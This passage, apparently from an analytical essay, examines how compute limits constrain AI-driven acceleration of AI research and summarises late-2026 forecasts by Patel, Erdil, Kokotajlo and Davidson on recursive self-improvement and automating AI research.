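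Final runs might stop growing while research compute kept increasing, for instance because a single run had become too expensive. Laboratories could then run more near-frontier experiments every year, which would remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. If that version is right, extra thinking would help much only on this path. On the other two paths, the number of near-frontier experiments either stays the same, because all compute is fixed, or falls by 25–40% a year, because research compute triples while final runs grow four- to fivefold. If final runs stopped growing, laboratories could also test candidates at full size, so fewer improvements would fail in the final run. But they still could not identify algorithms that need an even larger run to show their advantage.

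This path would also make outer loops harder to justify. By the break-even rule, a laboratory that spends nine times as much on research as on its final run needs a tenfold gain to recover the cost from that run. If research spending triples each year and spending on the final run stays the same, the necessary gain rises to 28× after one year and 82× after two. The laboratory would have to recover the money from many later runs, or from models that are cheaper to serve or do more valuable work.

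### Forecasts in November 2026

Forecasters disagree mainly about how far AI research can go on a fixed supply of compute. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Opinions have since moved towards faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

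Patel's main reason is the sudden success of AI in mathematics, where systems have solved hundreds of important problems by persistently connecting known ideas. He argues that AI research rewards this kind of work even more, because a new recipe only has to train a better model and needn't lead to a deep theory. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he adds that AI research has many measurable goals, such as a model's error on held-out text or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures do. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic data. Machine learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so AI systems might be able to do it too.

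The comparison with mathematics leaves out how much computation it takes to check an answer. A computer can verify a finished proof with very little calculation, but measuring a model's error on held-out text requires training the model first. AI researchers could produce ideas as fast as AI mathematicians produce proofs and still have to wait for training runs. If most progress comes from data, small runs may help less than Patel hopes, because choices about data are among the hardest to test reliably on small models.

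Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about a feedback loop that runs on a fixed pool of compute and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil said the evidence was too weak to expect such a loop to continue through many orders of magnitude. He gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's range lies within the 10–40% that Davidson gave in 2025. However, Davidson gave no date for his forecast and argued that compute limits would take effect late.
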